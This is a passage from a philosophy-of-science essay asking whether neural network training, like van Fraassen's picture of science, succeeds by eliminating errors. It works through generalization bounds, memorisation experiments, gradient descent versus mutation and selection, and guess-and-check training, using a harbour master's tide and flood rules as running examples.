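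The harbour master can choose ten centimetres as the standard of accuracy, but not whether formula 37 meets it. So van der Merwe is right that something outside the community does the eliminating. But none of this answers Lipton, because a formula that passed a test against the sea in March could have passed by luck, and then it would be no better than the others in April.

### Lucky forecasters

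Suppose a newspaper asks 1,024 people to predict each morning whether a share price will rise or fall that day, and drops anyone who is wrong. If they all decide by tossing a coin, about half will be dropped on the first day, about half of the rest on the second, and so on. After ten days we should expect one person to remain. The newspaper can truthfully explain that person's perfect record by saying that it eliminated everyone who failed, but the person still has an even chance of being wrong on the eleventh day.

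Now suppose someone starts with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) rules for answering a yes-or-no question and finds one that is right in all of 10,000 randomly chosen cases. This pool is vastly bigger than the newspaper's, but luck is no longer a credible explanation. A rule that is wrong in 1% of cases has a chance of about 2 in 10⁴⁴ of getting all 10,000 right. Even if all 2¹⁰⁰ rules were that bad, the chance that any of them would do so is less than 3 in 100 trillion.

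Both survivors come from a process that removed whatever failed, and neither explanation involves truth. They differ in how severe the test was relative to the size of the pool. Each extra case halves the number of coin-tossers, so ten cases would leave about one out of 1,024, and a hundred cases would leave about one out of 2¹⁰⁰. The remaining 9,900 cases are evidence that the surviving rule does better than guessing.

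### A guarantee without truth

Statisticians can turn this into a general guarantee. Let *H* be a finite list of rules fixed before anyone looks at the data, and let |*H*| be the number of rules on it. The cases come independently from a single source, and a rule's *true error* is the proportion of all cases from that source that it would get wrong.

Take a rule whose true error is greater than some number *ε*. It gets one random case right with a probability of less than 1 − *ε*, so it gets *n* independent cases right with a probability of less than (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. This is never more than exp(−*εn*), where exp is the exponential function. There are at most |*H*| such bad rules. The chance that at least one of them gets through cannot be greater than the sum of their separate chances, so it is less than |*H*| × exp(−*εn*). If we want this to be no more than some small number *d*, we can set the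 two equal and solve for *ε*:

*ε* = (ln |*H*| + ln(1/*d*)) / *n*

So, with probability at least 1 − *d*, every rule on the list that made no errors in *n* cases has a true error of at most *ε*.

For 2¹⁰⁰ rules, ln |*H*| is about 69.3. If we accept a 1% risk of being misled, ln(1/*d*) is about 4.6. Dividing their sum by 10,000 cases gives 0.0074, so any rule that survives should be wrong on no more than about 0.7% of new cases. For the forecasters, the same calculation gives (6.9 + 4.6)/10, or about 1.15. An error rate can't be higher than 1, so this bound gives us no information about the champion.

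Searching a huge pool weakens the guarantee surprisingly little, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the harbour master had picked a single rule in advance and it had passed the same 10,000 cases, the bound would be about 0.05%. Picking the survivor from 2¹⁰⁰ candidates makes the bound only sixteen times larger.

The formula depends only on the number of rules, the number of cases and the risk we are willing to take, not on whether a rule is true or mentions the moon. An astronomer with a fixed list of Ptolemaic systems could use it as well as a Copernican could. The selectionist's best answer to Lipton is that a theory that came from a limited pool and survived a long enough test will probably go on succeeding, whatever the reason for its success.

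### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones. If the town builds a breakwater, the harbour changes, and a formula that fitted every one of last year's measurements may fail at the next high tide. This condition is an exact version of Wray's requirement of a stable environment, without a doubtful claim about species. But the mathematics gives us no reason to believe that the environment is stable. Anyone who argues that it will be stable because it always has been is relying on the kind of inference that the guarantee was supposed to support.

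The cases must also be independent, and daily tide measurements are not. A formula that is right at noon on Monday will very likely be right at noon on Tuesday, so a month of daily measurements amounts to far fewer than 30 separate tests.

A less obvious condition is that the list must be short compared with the number of cases. Suppose the harbour master wants to predict whether the quay will flood from 20 yes-or-no facts about the day. There are 1,048,576 possible cases. If *H* contains every possible rule, it has 2 to the power of 1,048,576 rules, because a rule can give either answer in each case. After observing 10,000 different cases, she can rule out all but a tiny fraction of them. Yet for any case she hasn't seen, exactly half of the remaining rules predict a flood and half don't, so eliminating the others hasn't helped her predict it.

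Elimination therefore supports predictions only when something has already limited the candidate rules to a short list, and the bound does not explain why a short list should contain an accurate rule. If coin tosses decided floods, the bound would still be correct, because almost certainly no rule from a short list would survive 10,000 cases. When one does survive, we learn that the list contained a good rule. Boyd and his antirealist opponents disagree about why scientists' lists contain good rules, but the statistics can't settle that, since both sides would use the same |*H*|.

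The network from the first section, which recognises cats by the carpets and sofas around them, satisfies every condition of the bound as long as new photographs come from the same collection. A later section covers the separate question of whether selection can also produce concepts that still work when conditions change.

### Networks that memorise

The simple bound is useless for large networks. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can be set in up to 2 to the power of 32 million ways. If it makes no errors on 50,000 training photographs, the bound on its true error is about 44,400%. Many networks in use are thousands of times larger, yet they do well on new data.

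For a while researchers hoped that better measures of the size of the class would close the gap. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed why this was unlikely. They replaced every label in standard image collections with one chosen at random, so that a frog might be labelled "truck", and then trained ordinary networks on these labels using the usual methods. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, the networks learned the random labels perfectly, without many more training steps than usual. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a network reached 95.2% accuracy on its randomly labelled training examples. The networks could even memorise labels for images made of random noise.

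Nobody can predict a random label, so the network trained on random CIFAR-10 labels was wrong on about 90% of new photographs. The same type of network, trained in the same way on the same number of correctly labelled photographs, was right about most of them. A bound on the error rate that depends only on the type of network, the training method and the number of examples must be the same for both. It must be at least about 90% to be correct for the first network, so it does not help explain the success of the second.

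This is awkward for a selectionist account of neural networks. Both networks survived training because gradient descent removed their errors, but only one did well on new photographs. "Training removed whatever produced errors" is equally true of both, so some further fact has to explain the difference.

An engineer can easily tell which network is good by testing both on held-out photographs. Because the test evaluates one finished network rather than a long list of rules, 10,000 held-out cases give a far tighter guarantee than any theory of training provides. But the test has the same limitation as the harbour master's. It identifies a network that works without explaining why success on the training examples carried over to new ones.

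### Charging for the description

A better bound depends on the particular network that training found. We can decide in advance to give rules with shorter descriptions a larger share of the risk *d*, instead of dividing it equally among all the rules. In the bound above, 0.69 times the length of the survivor's description in bits then replaces ln |*H*|. A rule with a 100-bit description, even one from an infinite class, gets the same guarantee as a rule from a list of 2¹⁰⁰.

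This bound separates Zhang's two networks in principle. Writing down 50,000 random labels in ten categories takes at least about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them all needs a description at least that long, and the bound on its error is about 230%. A network that has found some regularity in the photographs could have a much shorter description. But to guarantee an error below 10% from 50,000 examples, the description would have to fit into about 900 bytes, roughly the space needed for 150 words of English.

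Predicting text is a more promising case, because there is so much text. A language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Nobody can do this without errors, so the bound has to allow for mistakes in training. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard version for independent cases. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, the loss on new cases exceeds the training loss by at most √[(ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/*d*))/(2*n*)], where *P* is the share given to the rule in advance, *d* is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and *n* is the number of training cases. For one of 2¹⁰⁰ rules with equal shares and 10,000 cases, this is about 6%, eight times the bound for a rule that makes no mistakes in training.

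### The tightest bounds for language models

Finzi and colleagues proved a sharper inequality for text and applied it to Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights. They shortened each model's description by rounding each weight to 4 bits, and they assumed about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the best model for a fixed amount of computing. In a typical case with 3-bit weights, they calculate that the loss on new tokens is at most about 1.8 *nats* higher than the training loss, which is about 2 nats. Nats are the units of the logarithmic loss described in the first section. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11 nats.

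A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 13%. For new tokens, the bound guarantees about 2%, while random guessing gives 0.002%. So the bound is loose, but it shows that the model has not merely memorised its training text.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a much shorter way to describe a network. It starts with two copies of an untrained model, a teacher and a student. The teacher learns from real text, while the student learns only from text it generates itself. At each step the student generates a numbered series of random samples, and the teacher picks one for the student to train on, so that the chosen samples look like the teacher's own output. Anyone who has the untrained student, the random seed and the list of chosen numbers can repeat the training and get the same student, so the list is a complete description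 of it. When the teacher and student nearly agree, almost any early sample will do, and its number takes few bits to record. The length of the list therefore depends on how much the two models differ during training, however many weights the student has.

With these descriptions, Qiu and colleagues obtained the tightest bounds so far for language models with up to a billion weights. For a model with 247 million weights that predicts text one character at a time, the loss on new text is guaranteed to exceed the loss on training text by at most 0.26 nats. The typical probability of the correct character is therefore at most about a quarter lower on new text. The bounds get tighter as models grow, though counting weights would suggest the opposite, because larger models need fewer bits to reach a given loss.

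Other methods have fallen far short of this result. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small. Random guessing would give a loss of 15.62 bits, and the model's measured loss is 7.37. For Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, against 17.97 for guessing. With 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is uninformative because it is worse than guessing.

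Even the best of these guarantees is narrower than it looks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that earlier bounds for language models apply to compressed versions and may not hold for the originals. A well-known bound for Meta's LLaMA 2, for example, covers a version with its weights cut to 2 bits each. Qiu and colleagues' guarantee likewise covers the student, not a model trained in the usual way. Like Finzi and colleagues, they bound the error token by token, so both guarantees cover other tokens that might have followed the passages in the training text, but not entirely new documents.

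The length of a model's description depends on what there is to learn from its data. When Qiu and colleagues trained models on several kinds of data, those trained on random strings had very short descriptions because they had learned almost nothing. Models trained on images had longer descriptions, and models trained on text had the longest. A network can combine a short description with a low loss only if its data contain regularities, which correspond to van Fraassen's regularities in nature.

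But regularities in the data do not guarantee that training will find a network with a short description. Zhang's networks were large enough to memorise the correct labels one by one, as they did the random ones. Finzi and colleagues admit that their argument, which is based on the course of training, "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". The reason may lie in gradient descent or in the networks themselves, and researchers have tried to find out which by choosing networks at random instead of training them.

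## How far does gradient descent resemble natural selection?

Choosing networks at random and keeping the ones that make few mistakes would be selection in the plainest sense. Gradient descent instead starts with one network and alters it, using the network's errors to calculate each change. Whether van Fraassen's explanation applies to trained networks depends on how much this difference matters.

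### One weight

Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and its loss is (*w* − 3)², so the best value of *w* is 3. Training starts at *w* = 0, where the loss is 9. The slope of the loss is 2(*w* − 3), which is −6 at the start, so a tiny increase in *w* lowers the loss by about six times that increase. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a step size, which the engineer chooses, and subtracts the result from *w*. With a step size of 0.1, *w* goes from 0 to 0.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. The slope there is −4.8, so the next step takes *w* to 1.08 and the loss to 3.69. Each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, and after 20 steps *w* is about 2.97.

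We could also solve the problem by adding a random number to *w*, keeping the change if the loss falls and undoing it otherwise. Suppose the first number is −0.4. The loss rises to 11.56, so we return *w* to 0. The next number, 0.5, lowers the loss to 6.25, so we keep it. We then try −0.2, which raises the loss, so we undo it. The fourth number, 0.7, brings *w* to 1.2 and the loss down to 3.24. This is slightly further than we got with two steps of gradient descent.

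The random method has to try a change to find out whether it helps, while gradient descent works this out from the slope beforehand. But gradient descent sometimes keeps a change that makes the loss worse, which the random method never does. With a step size of 1.1, the first step overshoots to *w* = 6.6, where the loss is 12.96, and the second goes to −1.32, where it is 18.7. Plain gradient descent doesn't eliminate anything, in the sense that it never undoes a step after comparing the new loss with the old one.

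### A million weights

In a larger network, the gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates all of them in a single pass from the output back to the input, which takes only a few times as much computation as calculating the loss once. Random guessing becomes less efficient compared with gradient descent as the number of weights grows. About half of all sufficiently small random changes still lower the loss, but nearly all of those lower it very little.

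To see why, we can split a random change into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. If each weight changes by a random amount of typical size *σ*, the part along the gradient also has typical size *σ*, because it is only one direction among a million. The whole change has a length of about √1,000,000 × *σ*, or 1,000*σ*. The cosine of the angle between the change and the gradient is therefore typically about 0.001. It would be 1 if they pointed the same way and 0 if they were at right angles. Finding a random direction with a cosine of even 0.01 would take more than 10²³ tries on average.

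The sideways movement also raises the loss, which usually curves upwards on either side, so the random changes have to be tiny. If the loss curves equally in every direction, like a round bowl, a network with a million weights improves about five million times more slowly per step by random change than by gradient descent.

Real networks seem to be much easier to improve at random than this. Their loss is sharply curved in a few directions and hardly curved in most others. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, argues that the slowdown depends on the sum of all these curvatures divided by the largest, rather than directly on the number of weights. For a million weights and the range of curvatures that researchers have reported in networks, Whitelam's formula gives a slowdown of about 24 to 470 times. The argument assumes a bowl-shaped loss,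 which real networks may not have, and Whitelam doesn't present it as a proof. But it would help explain how researchers have trained networks with a billion weights without gradients.

A bigger population helps surprisingly little. By the same analysis, producing a million mutants per generation and keeping the best gives only about a dozen times as much progress as producing one.

### Variation, inheritance and competition

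Grimmer's *Direct From Darwin* (2026) holds that Darwin's framework applies to anything with variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, expansion or persistence, whatever it is made of. Gradient descent has a counterpart to each of these, though the resemblance is often weak.

In biology, variation comes partly from mutations, which are copying errors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* describes them as blind, and an organism has no influence over which genes it carries. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates its changes from the model's error. Chance still plays a part, since the starting weights are random and engineers usually estimate the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. But each change is still calculated to reduce the error on that batch.

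A network's weights change only slightly from one training step to the next, which resembles inheritance. The resemblance is closer to inheritance as Jean-Baptiste Lamarck understood it, where an animal that strengthens a muscle through exercise passes the stronger muscle on to its young. Everything a network gains in training is likewise an acquired characteristic.

Competition is the weakest part of the comparison. Mice that run from cats leave more offspring than mice that don't, and for a while both kinds exist. Training usually involves one network, and each new set of weights overwrites the last, so the old weights don't compete with the new ones.

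### Instruction or selection?

Biologists have had to choose between these two kinds of explanation before. When a new microbe enters the body, the immune system produces antibodies that fit it. An early theory held that the microbe served as a template that moulded the antibody to its shape. Niels Jerne proposed instead that the body makes many different antibodies at random and multiplies the ones that happen to fit. Immunologists still accept Jerne's basic idea. Gary Cziko, in *Without Miracles* (1995), calls the template theory instructionist and Jerne's theory selectionist. Evolutionary biology had made the same change earlier, when Darwin's theory replaced Lamarck's. Cziko argues that selection also explains how people gain new knowledge, though he admits that most psychologists don't share this view.

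Cziko was following the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in 1960 that creative thought depends on blind variation and selective retention. Variations can be blind without being equally likely. Someone feeling for a light switch in the dark will search along the wall and ignore the ceiling, but still doesn't know which movement of the hand will find it. In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, Simonton (2013) describes an idea by how likely it is to come up, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the thinker already knew about its usefulness.

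By this standard, a gradient step is hardly blind. The slope determines the change, and we know beforehand that a short enough step will lower the loss on the examples used to calculate the slope. We can't be sure of this for longer steps, as the step size of 1.1 showed, and engineers often find a good step size by trial and error. But the steps themselves resemble the template theory much more than Jerne's, because the error shapes the network directly.

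Cziko concedes that neural networks without any randomness may learn some things without blind variation and selection, though he thinks this leaves them stuck with the architecture they started with. He also says that where instruction works, its success needs explaining, most likely by some earlier selection. Earlier selection seems unnecessary to explain gradient descent, because the slope of a smooth function shows which way is down, and we can prove that a short enough step in that direction lowers the loss.

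Training may still resemble science. Against Campbell, the philosopher Paul Thagard argued that scientists design their innovations to solve problems they have already recognised, and often look for hypotheses that would correct earlier errors. Cziko replies that having a purpose doesn't give scientists foresight. A physicist who wants a room-temperature superconductor still has to mix the chemicals to find out whether they work. This is a good reply, but it makes scientists only partly blind, so they fall somewhere between a mutating mouse and a network in training.

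### When mutation follows the slope

Selection differs less from instruction as the mutations get smaller. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a method like the guessing game with one weight. The method adds a small random number to every weight of a single network and keeps the change only if the loss doesn't rise. They proved that as the mutations become very small, the method, averaged over many runs, amounts to a form of gradient descent.

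Every small mutation has an equal and opposite one. If one of the pair lowers the loss, the other raises it, so the method keeps only the first. The surviving mutations all move downhill along the gradient, and these movements add up, while their sideways parts are as likely to go one way as the other and cancel out over many runs. The average movement is about 0.4*σ* per attempt, straight down the slope.

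Whitelam and colleagues tested this by using mutation and selection to train a network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave. Individual runs strayed from the path of gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it. In a deeper network with 7,489 weights, averaging 100 runs gave nearly the same weights as gradient descent. The method needs only a single network, not a population.

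But a network used to recognise cats would come from a single run, not the average of 1,000, and single runs can differ in how they handle new photographs. Suppose a tiny network is trained on the photo collection in which every cat is on a carpet and no dog is. One input is 1 when there is a cat, and another is 1 when there is a carpet. The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, and it should output 1 for a cat photograph. If both weights start at zero, the loss has the same slope for each, so gradient descent raises them together until each is 0.5. If the mutations are large, one random run might reach 0.7 for the cat and 0.2 for the carpet, while another reaches −0.3 and 1.2. These two networks have the same loss, but for a cat in a garden the first outputs 0.7 and the second outputs −0.3.

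Smaller mutations keep each run closer to gradient descent, but how small they need to be depends on the size of the network. On a uniform slope with a million weights, it takes about three million attempts before a run has moved further downhill than sideways. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) proves a related result for methods that average over many mutants. As the number of weights grows, the direction of their updates approaches the gradient, provided that the total length of a mutation shrinks towards zero.

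*Beyond Backpropagation* (2026) points out that, unlike gradient descent, selection with larger mutations can jump to distant settings that the local slope doesn't reveal, so gradient descent is at most a special case of mutation and selection. Variety in a population matters for the same reason. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) finds that, under certain conditions, an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are too similar can only climb the nearest peak.

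### What the shared equations show

Biologists described selection as movement up a slope long before anyone compared it with deep learning. Suppose half the animals in a herd have necks 1 metre long and half have necks 2 metres long, and the long-necked half leaves 12 offspring for every 8 from the other half. If the young inherit their parent's neck length exactly, the average rises from 1.5 to 1.6 metres. The Price equation, a general formula for changes in an average, expresses this gain of 0.1 metres as the variance in neck length (0.25) multiplied by the slope of relative reproductive success against neck length (0.4). Gradient descent also multiplies a slope, but by the step size instead of the variance.

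*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) extends this idea to a formula that covers natural selection, gradient descent, Bayesian updating and most other methods of learning. In this formula, each change is a force multiplied by a measure of scale, plus a bias such as momentum, plus noise. Frank says the formula is a way of dividing any change into parts, "not an empirical hypothesis".

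Frank's version of the Price equation is weak evidence that training is selection. If every animal in a herd had a neck of 1.5 metres, the variance in neck length would be zero and selection could not change it, however useful a longer neck might be. A single network has no variance either. If we apply the original Price equation to it literally, the selection term is zero, and the whole gradient step falls under the other term, which covers changes within individuals. Frank avoids this by letting the population shrink to a point and replacing the variance with some other measure of scale. The mathematics is fine, but the replacement removes the variance that made the process selection.

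Grimmer complains that Frank's formula can be used to classify an algorithm but not to identify the evolutionary process that would carry it out. He also finds the result of Whitelam and colleagues useless to biologists, because their rule for accepting mutations comes from physics. He instead divides an asexual population into lineages. The average of each lineage climbs the fitness slope at a rate that depends on the variation within it, and also drifts at random. Grimmer proves that if the variance of this drift equals the variance due to mutation minus any change in the lineage's own variance, the result is a faithful simulation of evolution. Gradient descent with noise of this variance qualifies, but Adam, a popular variant, qualifies only after Grimmer alters how it handles momentum.

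This connection is stronger than a shared formula. It shows that an evolving lineage can move as a network does in training, but it doesn't show that the network has a population.

In 2009 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed treating evolution as a restricted kind of machine learning, in which a candidate's overall performance affects what happens next but individual examples don't. Gradient descent can use individual examples. For each one in a batch, it can use the slope of the error with respect to every weight, which gives a million numbers for a network with a million weights, rather than a single measure of overall performance.

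### Competition inside a network

Perhaps the population is inside the single network, which contains many partial solutions that could compete with one another. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for this competition in networks that learn clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2 on a 12-hour dial. Such a network can represent the numbers as points around a circle. The possible circles differ in which numbers sit next to each other, and a dial with 59 numbers has 29 of them.

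The random starting weights contain faint traces of all these circles. During training, all but three to five fade to almost nothing. Ding and colleagues found that the stronger a circle was at the start, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. When they strengthened one before training, it survived nearly every time. More circles survived in networks with more room to represent each number, much as a larger habitat supports more species.

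This looks a lot like selection from blind variation, since nobody chose the starting strengths. The circles that survived mostly started out stronger. All the circles represent the same clock arithmetic and are equally true of it, so it would be wrong to explain the survival of some by saying they were truer than the rest.

Other partial solutions are harder to count as separate competitors. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to label handwritten characters. Each exercise showed two characters with their labels, then a third character that matched one of them. The network could copy the label from the matching example, or remember the right label from earlier training and look for it among the two shown. Copying dominated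 at first, but memory gradually replaced it.

Copying died out, as a species might, but the memory strategy that replaced it took over the components in the network's second layer that copying had used. An animal that outcompetes another doesn't usually take over its organs. The main change was in the first layer. When Singh and colleagues gave earlier versions of the network the second layer from the end of training, those versions behaved almost as before. The two strategies had also helped each other, because copying could not have emerged quickly unless memory had been slowly developing at the same time.

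Researchers can make the competition more literal. *Pruning as Evolution* (2026) treats groups of weights as populations that grow or shrink according to how much they contribute compared with the average, so a redundant group can die out even if it is useful. Ordinary gradient descent instead adjusts each weight according to its effect on the loss, whichever concept or strategy the weight belongs to.

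### Taking a network off the shelf

Some philosophers describe training as selection for a different reason. Roger White wrote in 2003 that a theory is a proposition, so nobody can mould it to fit the data. He described theorists as instead "selecting a theory off the platonic library shelf". Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, think this description fits machine learning with little change, because the architecture determines which weight settings are possible and training picks one of them.

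This is a reasonable way to talk, but it uses "selection" in a weaker sense than Darwin did. A million-weight network has more possible settings than anyone could write down, and a training run of 100,000 steps visits only 100,000 of them. It never tests the rest, so it can't have rejected them for failing. At each step, gradient descent uses the gradient at the current setting to find a better one nearby, and moves there. The final setting is one of the many possible ones, but training reaches it mostly by following gradients.

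The image also depends on what we count as a network. If every setting of the weights is a different network, training moves from one network to another. If a network persists while its weights change, as engineers usually assume, training moulds it.

In *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, Buchholz and Raidl (2022) compare training with Karl Popper's view of science, in which scientists reject hypotheses that conflict with observation and replace them with the simplest ones that don't. They argue that training rejects rules that fit the data badly and also tends towards simpler rules. They rely mostly on Imre Lakatos's version of the view, in which a hypothesis counts as falsified only when a better one replaces it. This is the right choice, because nearly every network makes some errors and a strict Popperian would have to reject any network that does.

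Buchholz and Raidl say the rejected rules lack empirical adequacy, but their standard is less demanding than van Fraassen's, because the training loss covers only the training examples. The comparison also fits gradient descent less well than it fits the guessing method, because a falsificationist tests a new hypothesis before preferring it to the old one, whereas gradient descent replaces the old weights without testing the new ones.

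### Where developers select

Selection in the ordinary sense happens in machine learning, though mostly outside the training run. Developers often train several networks from different random starting weights or with different step sizes, and save copies, called checkpoints, during training. They then compare the results on held-out data, keep the best network and discard the others. They also try new architectures, and other developers copy the ones that work. Cziko remarked that when a network needs an overhaul, the human researcher changes it, by blind variation and selection.

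The objections from the first half of the debate apply in full here. Choosing a checkpoint doesn't change its weights, so the choice explains why the developer has a good network but not why that network is good. Luck is also a problem again. Suppose a developer trains 200 networks that are all wrong on exactly 10% of photographs in the long run, and tests each on 1,000 held-out photographs. The best of them will probably have a test error between 7% and 8%, purely by chance. Careful developers therefore test their final choice again on data that played no part in choosing it. When Pizzochero and Ratti trained a small classifier to illustrate their argument, they avoided the problem by using the network from the end of training rather than selecting one by its held-out results.

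These choices are usually less blind than mutations, because developers have some idea of what will work. But they do choose among rivals and discard the rest, so van Fraassen's description applies literally.

### Which differences matter to van Fraassen

Gradient descent makes directed changes, and Thagard notes that scientists develop theories purposefully. Neither fact by itself undermines the comparison with natural selection, because van Fraassen's argument doesn't depend on where theories come from.

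The directions in which gradient descent changes the weights come from the error, which depends only on the network's outputs and the right answers. The comparison with natural selection would be undermined if they came instead from the property that the network is supposed to track. In the cat-and-carpet network, the slope was the same for both weights because nothing in the photographs could separate cats from carpets. An error signal can specify very precisely how to change the weights and still leave the network just as dependent on carpets. The result of Whitelam and colleagues also supports the comparison. If blind mutation and gradient descent arrive at nearly the same weights, it would be odd to say that the concepts in one network must track cats and those in the other need not.

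Because gradient descent makes directed changes, it can explain more than selection alone. The admission rule of Lipton's club couldn't explain why any one member has red hair, but gradient descent is more like a club that dyes its members' hair. A network that started out useless now labels its training photographs correctly because training altered it, so its history explains that particular network's success. Van Fraassen's explanation couldn't do this for a single theory. The network's history explains its success without appealing to truth, but it doesn't explain why the network also does well on new photographs.

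A more awkward difference is that van Fraassen's explanation relies on the many failed theories scientists have discarded, while a training run has no discarded rivals. The run's success depends instead on the fact that going downhill on the loss from a random starting point leads somewhere good. A selectionist has to add this as a premise. But the guarantees for new data still hold, because they depend on how many rules the network could have ended up with, whether or not any were tried and rejected.

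The missing unit of selection causes the most trouble for claims about learned concepts. The loss measures the whole network's performance, so an accurate network may contain concepts that contribute nothing, just as red hair spread along with fair skin. Other concepts may be useful only in combination. We can therefore explain why the network succeeds without knowing which of its concepts helped, or how. Ding and colleagues had to isolate the surviving circles to find this out. With one circle the network couldn't do the arithmetic, with two it still made large errors, and with three it made almost none.

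## Can elimination alone produce a network that generalises?

Researchers can train a small network without using gradients. They draw every weight at random, run the network on the training examples, and discard it if it gets any of them wrong. They repeat this with entirely new weights until a network gets every example right, then test that network on new data. This procedure, called *guess and check*, is about as close as machine learning comes to van Fraassen's picture of science, because it discards most of the rival networks and, as with the tide formulas, checking a network does not change it.

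### Sixteen rules for a flood

Suppose the harbour master wants to predict whether the quay will flood, knowing only whether there is a spring tide and whether the wind is onshore. There are four kinds of day, and a rule has to answer yes or no for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. She has seen days with neither, days with only a spring tide and days with only an onshore wind, and the quay stayed dry on all of them. These observations eliminate 14 of the rules. Of the two that remain, one predicts that the quay never floods, and the other predicts a flood only when a spring tide and an onshore wind coincide.

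She can't eliminate either of the two remaining rules, because both fit everything she has seen. If all 16 rules were equally likely at the start, these two are still equally likely.

Suppose she gets her rules from a tiny network instead. It multiplies each fact (1 for yes, 0 for no) by a weight, adds the results, and predicts a flood if the total is above a threshold. She draws the two weights and the threshold at random between −1 and 1, and throws away any network that gets one of the three observed cases wrong. On average, 14 of every 48 networks survive. Thirteen of those predict that the quay never floods, and one predicts a flood when tide and wind coincide. A surviving network predicts that flood only if its two weights add up to more than the threshold while each is below it, which is rare in random draws.

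The observations rule out the same answers in both versions, but the pools differ because some rules correspond to many more settings of the weights than others. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defines a network's prior over functions as the probability that random weights will produce each function. A network has a *simplicity bias* if this prior strongly favours functions with short descriptions, such as "never".

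The bias determines which of the tied networks is selected, but it may favour the wrong one. Spring tides and onshore winds both raise the water level, so anyone who knows the sea would worry about a day with both.

### Guessing a whole network

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) reported that guess and check did about as well as gradient descent when there were few training examples. The experiments used LeNet, a small image-recognition network, with more than 10,000 weights drawn between −1 and 1. The network had to tell apart two classes of picture, such as two handwritten digits, after 2 to 32 training examples, and was tested on 10,000 others. Chiang and colleagues noted that a network of this size can get every training example right and all 10,000 test examples wrong, so passing the check does not by itself guarantee that a network will generalise.

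They explained the result with the *volume hypothesis*. They proposed that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, the ones that generalise well take up much more volume than the ones that don't. Almost any method that finds a fit would then be likely to find one that generalises well.

The training sets had to be tiny. A network that answered by tossing coins would get *n* two-way examples right with probability 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1 in 65,000 for 16 examples and 1 in 4 billion for 32. Real networks can do better. The flood network passed its three cases 29% of the time, compared with 12.5% for coin tosses. But the number of guesses needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples, and nobody will ever guess a network that fits the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10.

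How easily guessing finds a network that fits the training data also affects how far we can trust that network. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) describe a way to apply the earlier bound for a finite list of rules to such networks. If finding a fit takes about a million guesses, the network came from a pool of about a million candidates, however many settings the weights could have had. With 1,000 training examples and a 1% risk of being misled, its error should be at most about 2%. But if networks fit the data only as often as coin tosses would, the number of guesses grows like 2ⁿ for n training examples, and the bound never falls below 69%, which is too high to be useful.

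Guess and check uses the data only to accept or reject each set of weights. If the accepted networks do better than chance on new pictures, their success comes from the architecture and the way the researchers drew the weights. Any further improvement from gradient descent with the same architecture and examples must come from the optimiser.

### What gradient descent adds

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the optimiser matters a good deal. They collected 2,000 LeNets using the usual form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with small random batches, and another 2,000 by guessing. All of them correctly classified the same 16 training images of zeros and sevens. When the weights started between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, the SGD networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and the guessed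 ones 82.8%.

But weights that large are a bad starting point for gradient descent. They make the network's outputs large, so once its answers are right, the loss is already low, its slope is nearly zero and training stalls. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did about as well as before, because multiplying a whole layer of LeNet's weights by a positive number doesn't change which answer the network gives.

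Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses, and they acknowledged that SGD would do much better without this restriction. Peleg and Hein reply that the losses of properly trained and guessed networks differ so much that the comparison is practically impossible. They also ran SGD on networks that had already passed the check, meaning that they made no mistakes on the training images. SGD still improved their accuracy on new images in almost every case. It could do so because the loss keeps falling as a network's right answers become more decisive.

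The guessed networks still did surprisingly well. Coin tosses would get 50%, so elimination with 16 examples accounts for about 33 of the 46 percentage points by which the best-trained networks beat chance. The remaining 13 points are a problem for explaining success by the removal of errors alone, since both methods removed every training error.

Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Widening the layers helped SGD but made almost no difference to guess and check, so they credit the improvement to the optimiser. Adding layers made guess and check worse and did not help SGD, which they attribute to the architecture. They warn that this may hold only for very small training sets.

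### A million training runs

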